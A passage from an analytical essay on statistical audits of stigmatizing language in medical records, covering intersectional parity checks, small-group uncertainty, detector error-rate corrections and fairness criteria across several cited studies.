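| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Applicants of gender A are admitted at a higher rate within each race but at a lower rate overall, because three-quarters of them belong to race 2, whose applicants have a lower admission rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An auditor who looked only at gender would conclude that the university was disadvantaging gender A.

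Software designed to be fair seems especially prone to gaps that separate checks miss. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes tests from 2019 in which common methods for making classifiers fair often met the requirement for each attribute alone but left substantial violations in combined groups. One likely reason is that these methods adjust a classifier until the overall rates match, which they can do by offsetting one subgroup's rate against another's. Clinicians aren't trying to match rates when they write notes, so there is less reason to expect the gaps in their notes to cancel out.

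### The Boston tests differed in more than their groups

Andrews and colleagues allowed ratios as low as 0.8 when they checked race and sex separately, but only ratios from 0.990 to 1.010 (ε = 0.01) when they checked them together. Because the combined check was stricter, the rise from zero violations to 110 can't show what they gained by combining the attributes.

A fair comparison would use one tolerance throughout. The paper doesn't give the flagged rates, but the eight groups' average scores, based on the total scores in its appendix, allow a rough comparison. Pooling the groups gives averages by race and by sex. The ratios below are not in the paper. Each is the lowest average divided by the highest:

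| Type of word | By sex | By race | By race and sex together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Judgment | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Negative | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Stigmatizing | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The last column has the lowest ratio in every row, as expected, because averaging over subgroups cannot widen a gap. But most of these gaps are also visible in the separate checks. Race alone gives a ratio below 0.8 for three of the four types of word, and sex alone does so for negative words.

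Counting the comparisons that fail shows how much depends on the tolerance. Each type of word has one comparison by sex, six by race and 28 between the combined groups:

| Allowed ratio of averages | Failures by race or sex alone | Failures by race and sex together |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 9 of 28 (32%) | 41 of 112 (37%) |
| 0.990 to 1.010 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 107 of 112 (96%) |

Checking race and sex together barely changes the share of comparisons that fail. Tightening the tolerance raises that share from about a third to nearly all.

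The separate checks also point to the combined groups at the extremes. For evidential words, Latino patients have the highest average by race and Asian patients the lowest, and women have a higher average than men. Among the combined groups, Latina women have the highest average and Asian men the lowest. If the gaps by race and sex multiplied, the ratio of Asian men's average to Latina women's would be about 0.63 (0.72 × 0.87). The actual ratio is 0.52, so the combined check shows a somewhat larger gap than the separate checks suggest, though the difference may be due to chance.

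Negative words are a better candidate for a gap that a separate check would miss. The average for Black women is 1.68 times that for White women, while the average for Black men is 0.92 times that for White men. When the sexes are pooled, Black and White patients have a ratio of 0.87, which passes the four-fifths threshold. But the finding is fragile because these words are so rare. Black women's total score is about 10, and it would be about 6 if they had the same average as White women. Four patients, each with one record containing one negative word, could account for nearly all of that difference.

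The study compared flagged rates, which can disagree with average scores. If ten patients in a hundred score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1, the same as if all hundred scored 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, the flagged rate is 10% in the first case and zero in the second. This may be why the researchers found no violations by race or sex even though several of the averages differ by more than a fifth. Another possible reason is that they compared the shares of patients without a flag, which are close to equal whenever flags are rare.

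The counts are also uncertain. The averages probably count some people more than once, and the Boston team apparently counted many records repeatedly. Their appendix lists 10.9 million records, while *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) started with about 2.1 million notes from the same database. The Boston team's paper does not explain its figure, but the repetition would not affect the scores if the team repeated the words along with the records.

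### Why White patients came out worst

The large number of records for White patients could explain why they ranked as the worst treated in the full data if the test compared totals instead of rates. The scores for evidential words show the difference:

| Group | Total score | Average per 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,328 | 6.5 |
| White women | 1,127 | 7.3 |
| Black women | 222 | 8.8 |
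| Black men | 157 | 7.7 |
| Latino men | 85 | 8.2 |
| Latina women | 69 | 10.5 |
| Asian women | 41 | 8.0 |
| Asian men | 38 | 5.5 |

White patients rank first by total for all four types of word, followed by Black women, with Asian patients last, and the paper describes the result this way. The order by average is quite different, with Latina women first and White men second to last.

The few comparisons that passed fit the same pattern. The paper names three: Asian men and Asian women for evidential words and for judgment words, and Asian men and Latina women for negative words. In each case, the two groups have the closest totals for that type of word, but their averages are not especially close. For evidential words, the average for Asian men is about a third lower than for Asian women, one of the larger gaps between two groups of the same race.

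The test can't have compared exactly these totals, because even the three closest pairs have ratios of 0.92 to 0.98, which are outside the permitted range. But it probably compared something that grows with group size. The separate checks seem to have compared something else, since the races that fared worst and best in them also have the highest and lowest averages. If so, the two sets of results differ in the quantity compared, as well as in the tolerance and the groups.

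The researchers' second run, with 500 records from each group, removes the effect of group size, because totals and averages produce the same ranking when the groups are equal. This run is the better comparison, but it uses only a small fraction of the available data for White men, so their rate becomes as uncertain as that of a small group. Latino men ranked worst for stigmatizing words in these samples, although four other groups have higher averages in the full data. Another draw of 500 might well produce a different ranking.

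### What chance does to small groups

Combining attributes divides patients into smaller groups, whose rates are less certain. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the true rate:

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of patients)

Suppose the true flagged rate is 5% in every group. For the 15,399 White women in the Boston data, the observed rate would have a standard error of 0.18 percentage points and would fall between 4.7% and 5.3% about 95% of the time. For the 512 Asian women, the standard error would be 0.96 points and the range would be 3.1% to 6.9%.

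A comparison of these two groups would then fail the four-fifths threshold about a quarter of the time, even though their true rates are identical. With an ε of 0.01, it would fail about 96% of the time. Even a comparison between White men and White women, the largest groups, would fail about 83% of the time. Across all 112 comparisons, chance would produce about 106 violations on average in data with no true disparity, or about 99 if the true rate were 20%. The published total of 110 is therefore close to what we would expect if clinicians wrote about every group in the same way. It isn't evidence that they did, because a test this strict would find violations in nearly every comparison either way.

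The problem is worse when an audit reports only the largest gap. If all eight groups had a true rate of 5%, the lowest observed rate would typically be about 0.7 times the highest, compared with about 0.97 for men and women alone. With more groups, it is more likely that one rate will be unusually high and another unusually low by chance, and these extremes come mostly from small groups. An auditor who saw the ratio drop from 0.97 to 0.7 after combining race and sex might mistake this chance variation for a disparity that the separate checks had missed.

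The ratio of 0.12 for negative words rests on little data. The scores of all 512 Asian women add up to 0.41. One more patient with a single record containing a single negative word would add 1 to this total and more than triple the group's average. Asian men would then have the lowest average, and the ratio between the lowest and highest groups would rise from 0.12 to 0.34.

Adding attributes makes the groups smaller still. Four types of insurance would turn the eight Boston groups into 32, with 496 pairs to compare and an average of 128 Asian women per type. Kearns and colleagues also warn against choosing groups after seeing the results, since one can accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. An auditor of medical notes who was free to define any group could always choose the patients whom the detector flagged, a group with a flagged rate of 100%. Auditors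 therefore need to choose the groups in advance and keep them few enough that each contains a reasonable number of patients.

One remedy is to adjust the rates of small groups before comparing them. Foulds and colleagues propose a smoothed estimate, which for a yes/no flag is

(flagged patients + α) / (all patients + 2α)

Here α is a small number that the analyst chooses to prevent rates of exactly zero, which would make some ratios infinite. But the formula also pulls every rate toward 50%, which can distort ratios when flags are rare. For example, if one group has 1 flagged patient out of 100 and another has 100 out of 10,000, both rates are 1%. With an α of 1, the smoothed rates are 2.0% and 1.0%, which gives a ratio of about 0.5 instead of 1.

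Pulling small groups toward the overall rate avoids this. Statisticians call the approach partial pooling, and a simple version is

(flagged patients + *k* × overall rate) / (all patients + *k*)

The number *k* controls how strongly each group's estimate is pulled toward the overall rate. If the overall rate is 5%, *k* is 500, and the detector flags 7% of both Asian women and White women, the pooled estimate is 6.0% for the 512 Asian women and 6.9% for the 15,399 White women. The estimate for the smaller group moves much further. An analyst can choose *k* from the data, using a smaller value when the groups differ by more than chance would explain.

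For a check on race and sex, it makes more sense to pull each group's rate toward the one predicted from the separate effects of race and sex. The estimate for Asian women would then draw on data from Asian men and other women. Any remaining gap between a group's rate and that prediction is evidence that the combination matters. But pooling also shrinks real disparities, most of all in the smallest groups, which may have the strongest reason to complain. An audit that uses pooling should also publish the raw counts.

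### Do race and sex interact in clinicians' wording?

Unequal rates among combined groups don't establish an interaction, which means that the gap between races differs between women and men.

Whether race and sex interact can depend on the measure. Suppose the flagged rate is 10% for White men and 20% for both White women and Black men. The rate for Black women will be 30% if the two 10-point differences add up, or 36% if the two odds ratios multiply. A rate of 36% would therefore show an interaction in percentage points but none in odds ratios. Demographic parity compares rates, but most medical studies test for interactions in odds ratios, so a finding of "no interaction" does not rule out an extra gap in the rates.

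*Testimonial Injustice* (2021), a study led by Mary Catherine Beach, provides the most direct evidence on doubt language and is the source of the Boston team's evidential and judgment words. It covered 9,251 notes about 3,374 Black and White patients at an outpatient clinic. Notes about Black patients contained more evidentials and were more likely to contain a judgment word or a quotation from the patient. Notes about women differed from notes about men only in having more quotations.

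For evidentials, the researchers found a statistically significant interaction between race and sex (p = 0.007). These are the average differences per note before adjustment:

| Group | Evidentials per note, compared with White men |
|---|---|
| White women | +0.44 |
| Black men | +1.80 |
| Black women | +1.72 |

Notes about Black women contained 1.72 more evidentials than notes about White men, and slightly fewer than notes about Black men. If the gaps by race and sex had added up, the difference between Black women and White men would have been 2.24. The racial gap was therefore larger among men, the reverse of what people usually expect when they argue that Black women face a double disadvantage. The check by sex alone found no difference in evidentials, so it missed a gap between White women and White men.

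However, this interaction mostly disappears once the analysis adjusts for which physician wrote each note. Black patients were more likely to see physicians who used more evidentials for everyone. After adjustment, the racial gap was 0.42 evidentials per note among men and 0.32 among women. The published confidence intervals imply that chance would produce a difference at least this large between the two gaps about half the time. The same calculation on the unadjusted gaps gives a p-value of 0.007, so the reported interaction very likely comes from the unadjusted analysis. The gap between White women and White men was also no longer clear after adjustment. For judgment words and quotations, the study found no significant interaction.

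Because of this result, Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis of hospital admission notes with a term for the interaction between race and sex, and found no interaction. Their study was much larger, but interactions are harder to estimate precisely than overall gaps. When four groups are about equal in size, the standard error for the interaction is roughly twice the one for race. Given the precision of their result for race, they could have missed a difference between odds ratios of 1.15 among men and 1.27 among women. They also measured whether a note contained any doubt term, while the earlier study counted evidentials. A test that records only whether a common word appears can miss a difference in how often clinicians repeat it.

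Markowitz tested for interactions between race and sex on six measures of language, using 1.85 million notes from the same Boston database that Andrews and colleagues used. The analysis accounted for the patient, the hospital stay, the diagnosis and the writer. Two of the six interactions were significant. Notes about Black women contained the fewest positive emotion words and the most "cognitive processing" words, such as "although" and "perhaps", which Markowitz takes as a sign that the writer was working through uncertainty. Only the result for positive emotion (p = 0.002) would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests, and the result for cognitive processing (p = 0.019) would not.

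This is the best evidence so far that notes about Black women differ in ways that race and sex do not predict separately. But neither measure is about doubt or blame, and the word counts ignore context. In one of the paper's examples, a heart-tracing report mentions "lead reversal between lead V1–V2". The software counted "lead" as a cognitive word both times, although a lead here is part of the recording equipment. The measure could therefore differ between groups because of how often patients have heart tracings, or what the tracings show, even if clinicians think about the patients in the same way.

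More recent audits have not checked race and sex together. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, which also uses the Boston records, reports gaps by race and by sex separately. Its sample would not support much more, with 353 Asian patients and only 16 Native American patients. The estimated rate of doubt markers for Native American patients was 1.01 times the rate for White patients, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 2.63. Dividing the 16 patients by sex would widen this already wide interval.

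The Johns Hopkins data are large enough for a much better combined check. Beach and colleagues adjusted for gender in their study of 13 million notes, but did not report whether the racial gap differed between women and men. Asian men are the smallest of the eight groups defined by race and male or female gender, with 238,968 notes. If their flagged rate were 0.43%, the rate for all Asian patients, its standard error would be about 0.013 percentage points, assuming the notes were independent. Repeated notes about the same patients would increase the error, but probably not enough to hide a gap as large as the one between Black and White patients. Publishing the number of flagged notes for each of the eight groups would let anyone run the separate and combined checks with the same tolerance.

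## Notes about gender-expansive patients: when the detector errs more for one group

A combined check can only compare groups that are identified in a hospital's data. Gender-expansive patients, such as transgender and nonbinary people, seldom appear as a group in those data. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) identified these patients by searching the text of the notes. They found stigmatizing language more than twice as often in these patients' notes as in other patients' notes. They also measured how often detectors made mistakes for each group, which few audits do. Their best detector had a false-positive rate about 16 percentage points higher for gender-expansive patients. A difference that large can create a gap in flagged rates or hide one.

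### Finding the patients and labelling their notes

The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and date from 2008 to 2019. The researchers searched all 331,794 notes for words such as "transgender" and "nonbinary", found 377 candidates, and picked 377 other notes for comparison. They read all 754. In 11 of the candidates, the gender word referred to someone else, such as a relative, so they moved those notes to the comparison group. That left 366 notes about gender-expansive patients and 388 about others.

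Two of the authors labelled the notes by hand. They counted a note as stigmatizing if at least one passage challenged the patient's credibility or called the patient obstinate, criticized the patient for not following medical advice, or described the patient's behaviour negatively ("Pt agitated"). The last category included misgendering, defined here as using pronouns, names or other gendered words that conflict with the identity documented in the same note. The labellers agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

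| Stigmatizing language | Gender-expansive patients | Other patients | Parity ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With misgendering | 62.3% | 25.5% | 0.41 | 4.87 (3.54 to 6.70) |
| Without misgendering | 41.8% | 25.5% | 0.61 | 2.12 (1.54 to 2.91) |

The second row, which leaves out misgendering, is the fairer comparison because the researchers looked for misgendering only in the notes about gender-expansive patients. Its ratio still fails the four-fifths threshold, and so does the ratio of notes without stigmatizing language, at 0.78. The choice of outcome, which decided the result at Johns Hopkins, therefore makes no difference here. But leaving out misgendering excludes a problem that appeared in 41.5% of the notes about gender-expansive patients.

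The odds ratios adjust for age, race and primary language. Adjusting for age was necessary because the two sets of notes differ widely in age, even though the researchers tried to choose comparison notes with a similar age distribution. Patients under 30 account for 46% of the notes about gender-expansive patients and 11% of the others. Age doesn't explain the gap, though, because without misgendering it is still roughly 10 to 16 points in each of the study's four age bands.

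In another check, the researchers repeatedly drew subsamples with equal numbers from both groups at each combination of age, race and language. They report 307 notes per group in every draw, but the published age counts allow at most 180 per group, so the subsamples can't have been balanced by age as the paper describes.

The study had no data on psychiatric illness or substance use. If clinicians mention gender identity mostly during psychiatric admissions, the search would have found notes with more words like "agitated" for that reason alone. The researchers also treated notes about the same patient as independent, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

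The gap between gender-expansive patients and the comparison group was larger for White patients than for Black patients. In the comparison group, 48% of notes about Black patients were stigmatizing, against 22% of notes about White patients. Among gender-expansive patients, the rate was 63% for both. Xue and colleagues suggest a "saturation effect", in which notes about Black patients already contain so much stigmatizing language that gender identity adds little. A yes/no label would produce this pattern, because it counts a note once however much stigmatizing language the note contains. But there were only 43 notes about Black gender-expansive patients, and the interaction between race and gender identity was not significant once misgendering was left out.

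### Why the recorded sex field misses them

A parity check on the recorded sex field could not have found this gap. The field in MIMIC-IV is either male or female, and for gender-expansive patients such fields often give the sex assigned at birth, so the check would have split these patients between two much larger groups. Their 366 notes are about 0.1% of the database. Even if all 366 were stigmatizing and came from patients with the same recorded sex, they could raise the rate for that sex by only about 0.2 percentage points.

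Gender-expansive patients may become harder to find in American medical records. Guidance from ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software, requires developers to show that their software can record sex as female or male, but no longer that it can record gender identity. ONC's *USCDI Version 3.1* (2025), a standard list of data for hospitals to exchange, removed or updated its entries for sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. Clinicians can still record gender identity, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Will No Longer Be Required To Record Patients’ Sexual Orientation*.

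Searching the text is a reasonable substitute, but it finds only the patients whose identity someone wrote down. Suppose clinicians mention gender identity in a third of the notes about gender-expansive patients, and stigmatizing language appears in 40% of those notes and 25% of the rest. The rate for the whole group is 30%, but a keyword search would give 40%. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows more generally that errors in assigning people to groups distort a measured disparity when those errors are related to the outcome.

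The labellers could mark misgendering only when the note documented the patient's gender identity. If a clinician ignored that identity and used the wrong pronouns throughout, the search would find nothing.

### How errors change the flagged rate

Reading 754 notes by hand is possible, but reading 13 million is not, so large audits depend on a detector. Its flags include stigmatizing notes that it catches and harmless notes that it flags by mistake. If the true rate is the share of notes that really are stigmatizing, then

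flagged rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Suppose 10 notes in 100 are stigmatizing. A detector with a TPR of 0.8 catches 8 of them, and with an FPR of 5% it also flags 4.5 of the other 90, so the flagged rate is 12.5%.

Here are two invented comparisons:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
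| First hospital, group A | 10% | 0.8 | 15% | 21.5% |
| First hospital, group B | 10% | 0.8 | 5% | 12.5% |
| Second hospital, group A | 20% | 0.5 | 2% | 11.6% |
| Second hospital, group B | 10% | 0.9 | 2% | 10.8% |

At the first hospital, clinicians write about both groups equally well, but the notes fail the four-fifths threshold with a ratio of 0.58. At the second, clinicians use stigmatizing language twice as often about group A, but the detector misses half of that language, so the notes pass with a ratio of 0.93.

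A detector could quite plausibly err more for one group. When Xue and colleagues applied detectors trained on other notes to a new set without changing them, the detectors did well on the comparison notes but missed more of the stigmatizing language about gender-expansive patients. Part of the reason was misgendering, which detectors easily miss because it causes few problems in notes about most patients.

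If the error rates are the same in both groups, the formula simplifies:

gap in flagged rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in true rates

If a detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% for both groups, a real gap of 10 points shows up as 7.5 points. Beach and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that equal error rates would make the disparity at Johns Hopkins look smaller than it is.

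False positives matter most when stigmatizing language is rare, because nearly all the notes are then harmless and any of them could be falsely flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on online content, shows that when 0.1% of items break the rules, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. At Johns Hopkins, a false positive rate about 0.4 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients would have been enough to produce the entire crude gap, and the detector's overall accuracy is little help in ruling out a difference that small.

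The Rutgers test notes show how much the choice of detector can matter. Xue and colleagues trained several models on 80% of their notes and tested them on the remaining 151. The flagged rates below follow from the precision and recall they published for two of the models, with misgendering included. The two are BERT, a general-purpose language model, and their most accurate detector, a Longformer (a model that can read long documents) that they had already trained in stages on stigmatizing language.

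| Share of test notes | Gender-expansive patients | Other patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigmatizing, according to the labellers | 62.5% | 25.3% | 37 points |
| Flagged by BERT | 70.8% | 22.8% | 48 points |
| Flagged by the Longformer | 58.3% | 29.1% | 29 points |

On the same notes, BERT overstates the gap by about 11 points and the Longformer understates it by about 8. BERT flagged 14 of the 27 harmless notes about gender-expansive patients, compared with 5 of the 59 about other patients. It may have learned to treat words such as "transgender" as a sign of stigma. That shortcut would often work here, because a detector that flagged every note about a gender-expansive patient and no others would be right 69% of the time.

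The Longformer also raised false alarms more often for gender-expansive patients (7 of 27, compared with 6 of 59), but it doesn't exaggerate the gap. It missed more of their stigmatizing notes as well, and with a true rate above 60%, the misses outnumber the false alarms. An auditor therefore can't tell from a gap in the FPR alone which way the flagged rates are wrong.

### Correcting the rates

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

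true rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (21.5 − 15) / (80 − 15), or 10%, for group A at the first hospital and (11.6 − 2) / (50 − 2), or 20%, for group A at the second. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and medical researchers have used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, which is mathematically the same problem.

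To make the correction, people must label a sample of each group's notes, and the detector must score the same notes. The sample must include notes that the detector did not flag. Reviewing only the flagged notes takes less work and shows how many flags are correct, but it doesn't show how many stigmatizing notes the detector missed.

Estimating a detector's true positive rate (TPR) takes many labeled notes when stigmatizing language is rare. If 1% of notes are stigmatizing, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten. A detector that caught eight of them could have a TPR anywhere from about 50% to 95%. An auditor can label a larger share of the flagged notes and weight the results to correct for the oversampling, but any stigmatizing notes among the unflagged ones will still be few and hard to find.

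Chen and colleagues also examine a method that subtracts the detector's average error in the labelled sample from the flagged rate, without using the TPR or FPR. Suppose the detector flags 21.5% of a group's notes. In a random sample of 500 of those notes, it flags 22% and the labellers mark 10.5% as stigmatizing. The detector's rate in the sample is 11.5 points too high, so the corrected rate for the group is 10%. They proved that in large samples this estimate varies less by chance than the Rogan–Gladen one, but each group and each hospital needs its own labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the Rogan–Gladen error rates can be reused on new notes only if the detector makes mistakes at the same rates there.

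The Rogan–Gladen correction also becomes unstable when the detector is poor. With a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 40%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. If the flagged rate is lower than the estimated FPR, the formula gives a negative rate, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets to zero. A group's corrected rate may therefore be zero only because of sampling error.

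### Why equalized odds suits a detector better than parity

Researchers sometimes use demographic parity to certify a detector as fair. Using it on these notes would hide the disparity. Out of 100 notes from each group, about 62 on gender-expansive patients and 26 on other patients are stigmatizing. A detector that had to flag equal numbers might flag 44 from each group. It would then miss at least 18 stigmatizing notes about gender-expansive patients and falsely flag at least 18 notes about other patients. A hospital that used this detector to audit its clinicians would find parity however badly they wrote about one group, because the detector must flag both groups equally.

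Equalized odds avoids this problem. If the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, equal true rates give equal flagged rates. If the detector is also better than guessing, a real gap shows up in the right direction, though it appears smaller than it is. The detector must also be accurate, because one that flags nothing still meets equalized odds.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* also argues that equalized odds gives developers a reason to collect better data on everyone outside the majority, because a detector that works well only for the majority fails the test.

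The Longformer falsely flagged 26% of harmless notes about gender-expansive patients, compared with 10% for other patients. Its flags were still correct more often for gender-expansive patients (83%, compared with 74%) because stigmatizing notes are much more common in that group. Checking only the flagged notes would therefore give the wrong impression that the model is more reliable for gender-expansive patients.

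Xue and colleagues tried to reduce this 15.76-point gap in the false positive rate. The model normally flags a note if it gives the note a probability of at least 0.5 of being stigmatizing. The researchers used the training notes to choose a separate threshold for each group. They focused on false positives because they saw the detector as a tool for auditing documentation, where false alarms would bring extra scrutiny to notes about one group. On the test notes, the gap fell to 6.65 points and accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.4%.

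These changes involve very few notes. The smaller gap comes from 5 false alarms out of 27 for gender-expansive patients and 7 out of 59 for the others. That is a change of three notes in all, and accuracy improved by one note out of 151. The original gap could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 34 points. With misgendering left out, the gap started at only 3.72 points and fell to 2.98.

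The study also reports that the gap in the TPR fell from 7.22 points to nearly zero, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Raising a threshold can only remove flags, both correct and false, and lowering it can only add them. The drop from 7 false alarms to 5 means the threshold for gender-expansive patients must have gone up, so the detector can't have caught more of their stigmatizing notes. The threshold for other patients must have gone down, so the detector can't have caught fewer of theirs. Since the TPR was already lower for gender-expansive patients, the gap should have stayed the same or grown. Perhaps the researchers retrained the model between the two tests.

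One threshold per group can usually equalize the TPR or the FPR, but not both. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing between thresholds at random for some cases, which would be an odd way to decide which clinicians hear about their notes. Separate thresholds also require data on which patients are gender-expansive, which the records lack.

An audit that only compares groups can avoid these difficulties. Auditors need the detector's error rates in each group to correct the flagged rates, but the error rates don't have to be equal. Equalized odds matters more when the detector's flags have consequences for individual notes.

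### Other groups and other hospitals

*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* measured error gaps by sex, age and race, using sentences from the same Boston database. It argues that equal performance, which requires similar error rates across groups, is a better standard for detecting stigmatizing language than equal allocation, which divides a resource such as kidney transplants evenly.

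The study compared two kinds of detector. Fine-tuned models had learned from 3,543 labelled sentences, while prompted models received only instructions and at most 32 labelled examples. The table gives the largest gap in the TPR, averaged over the models of each kind:

| Gap in the TPR | By sex | By age | By race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 3.7 points | 7.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Prompted models | At most 0.7 points | At most 1.0 point | At most 1.3 points |

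The best fine-tuned model was a little more accurate overall, with an F1 score of 0.93 compared with 0.90 for the best prompted model. The study suggests that fine-tuned models pick up imbalances in their training data, and this is plausible. But the gaps by race for the prompted models are surprisingly small. Only 69 of the stigmatizing sentences were about Asian patients, so chance alone would typically move the TPR for that group by about four points, even if the study had pooled all of them. I would want to see this result repeated on more data before using it to choose a detector.

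The study also could not count stigmatizing sentences that its word list missed. It used recorded sex, so the small gaps it found between men and women are not evidence about gender-expansive patients.

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*. They trained and tested models on passages from obstetrics and gynecology notes at Mount Sinai in New York, where the best fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.96 and the best prompted one 0.87. On Boston discharge summaries, the fine-tuned model's score fell to 0.66 (the paper reports a 44% drop, but its scores imply about 31%) and the prompted model's fell to 0.62. A model trained on the Boston notes, which cover many specialties, had a smaller drop when tested on the New York notes, from 0.80 to 0.71.

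Words change meaning between specialties. In the New York notes, "difficult" could describe the extraction of a baby, while in Boston it described a patient as a "difficult historian". Landi and colleagues conclude that differences between specialties matter more than differences between hospitals, but their data can't separate the two, because the New York notes came from one specialty and the Boston notes from a mixture. The choice of passages may also explain some of the drop. The Boston sample had five passages for each of 55 keywords, and 13 of the keywords never appeared in the New York notes, so the model had no examples of them to learn from.

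A detector that ignores who the patient is can still make more mistakes about women if it works badly on obstetrics notes, because patients differ by specialty. The drop in accuracy also limits the correction formula, since an auditor can't safely apply error rates measured in the emergency department to the maternity ward.

### When the labels are wrong

All these error rates depend on the human labels being correct. Xue and colleagues' labellers could see which patients were gender-expansive and knew what the study was about. The researchers acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias, which they tried to limit with written guidelines and practice rounds.

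Two labellers can agree closely and still make the same mistakes, because they may share the same expectations. Suppose 35% of the notes about gender-expansive patients are really stigmatizing, and both labellers mark all of these plus the same tenth of the harmless notes. The labelled rate would be 41.5%. A perfect detector would then appear to miss 16% of the stigmatizing notes about this group, and correcting its flagged rate for those apparent misses would change it from the right answer, 35%, to 41.5%.

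When annotators disagree, the correction depends on whose labels the auditor uses as the reference. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% with one annotator as the reference and 24.0% with the other. A difference that large could easily reverse the result of a parity check.

The people who label notes are also seldom the people described in them. Landi and colleagues used three annotators with clinical training, and they point out that patients might read the same passages differently. They instructed the annotators to label template text as neutral, but a patient who reads "noncompliant" in her record cannot tell that the word came from a template. Asking gender-expansive patients to label some of the notes would show whether the detector misses wording that they find stigmatizing and clinicians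 do not.

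## Recorded primary-care visits: parity used to certify the classifier

Xue and colleagues tested their detector by comparing its mistakes in each group. In *Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2024) compared only their software's predictions. They found no significant difference between White and non-white patients and concluded that the software was fair. They then ran it on more patients, found differences, and attributed them to the clinicians.

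The study used recorded conversations instead of notes, and its classifiers labeled qualities such as warmth instead of language expressing doubt. The same reasoning applies because a classifier still turns text into a yes or no, and the audit still compares the share of yeses in each group. For most of these qualities, a yes is favorable to the patient.

### From recordings to predictions

The recordings come from a 2002–2006 trial of a short course that taught physicians to organize visits around patients' concerns. The trial recorded 782 primary-care visits, each with a different patient, 630 of whom were White. Chen and colleagues pooled everyone else as "non-white", because no other group had more than 45 people. Pooling can hide gaps that offset each other, such as those for Black and Asian patients at Johns Hopkins.

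A trained observer had rated 91 of the visits, 17 of them with non-white patients. The observer scored each signal from 1 to 6 in 512 segments of about three minutes each. *ConverSense* (Bedmutha, Tsedenbal and colleagues, 2024) describes similar ratings of recordings from the same trial. There, a 3 meant neutral, and the raters agreed on 80.7% of their first pass and settled the rest by discussion.

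Most ratings were close to average, so Chen and colleagues reduced them to "high" (above the average for that signal) or "low". A small difference in the average could therefore change a rating's label. A neutral 3 counted as low if the average was 3.1, but high if it was 2.9.

Speech-recognition software transcribed the audio. For each of 17 signals, the researchers trained a separate BERT classifier to predict from the words alone whether a segment would be rated high. The average accuracy was 90.1%, but when a label is rare, a classifier can be highly accurate without ever detecting it. Patient irritation was high in only 2% of segments, so a classifier that always answered "low" would be 98% accurate.

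The automatic transcripts were poor, with a word error rate of 43% from one version of the software and 55% from another, although the researchers' method of calculating these rates may exaggerate them. Yet the classifiers ranked segments better with automatic transcripts than with human ones, and best with the version that made more errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may benefit from the errors. Alternatively, the classifiers may have partly recognized the visits. If some segments of a visit are used for training and others for testing, a classifier can learn that a particular clinician usually gets high ratings. For this reason, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) recommends keeping all of one person's texts in either the training set or the test set when the classifier will be used on new people.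 Chen and colleagues do not report how they split their segments.

A later result makes this possibility more worrying. In *Can Language Models Understand Social Behavior in Clinical Conversations?*, Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested BERT on clinicians it had not seen in training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high segments and on low ones, was 0.581, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

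### A test for the software, then a finding about clinicians

To check that a difference in the classifiers' accuracy would not be mistaken for a difference in clinicians' behaviour, Chen and colleagues calculated the parity difference for each signal on coded segments set aside for testing. They then used a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 new samples of the same size from these segments and allowing the same segment to be drawn more than once. They recalculated the difference for each sample and used the middle 95% of the results as its interval.

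All 17 intervals contained zero. The researchers concluded that the predictions were "fair and unbiased" and that the classifiers' performance could not explain any racial differences they found later.

The second step was to run the classifiers on the 691 uncoded visits, 135 of them with non-white patients. Seven signals differed significantly by race:

| Signal | Coded segments: White rate minus non-white rate, in percentage points (95% interval) | Uncoded visits: higher for |
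|---|---|---|
| Clinician warmth | +9.5 (−11.2 to 28.5) | White patients |
| Clinician dominance | −0.2 (−17.5 to 19.3) | White patients |
| Clinician engagement | −10.9 (−23.8 to 4.5) | White patients |
| Clinician attentiveness | −13.1 (−34.5 to 8.6) | White patients |
| Clinician interactivity | +3.5 (−16.0 to 21.5) | Non-white patients |
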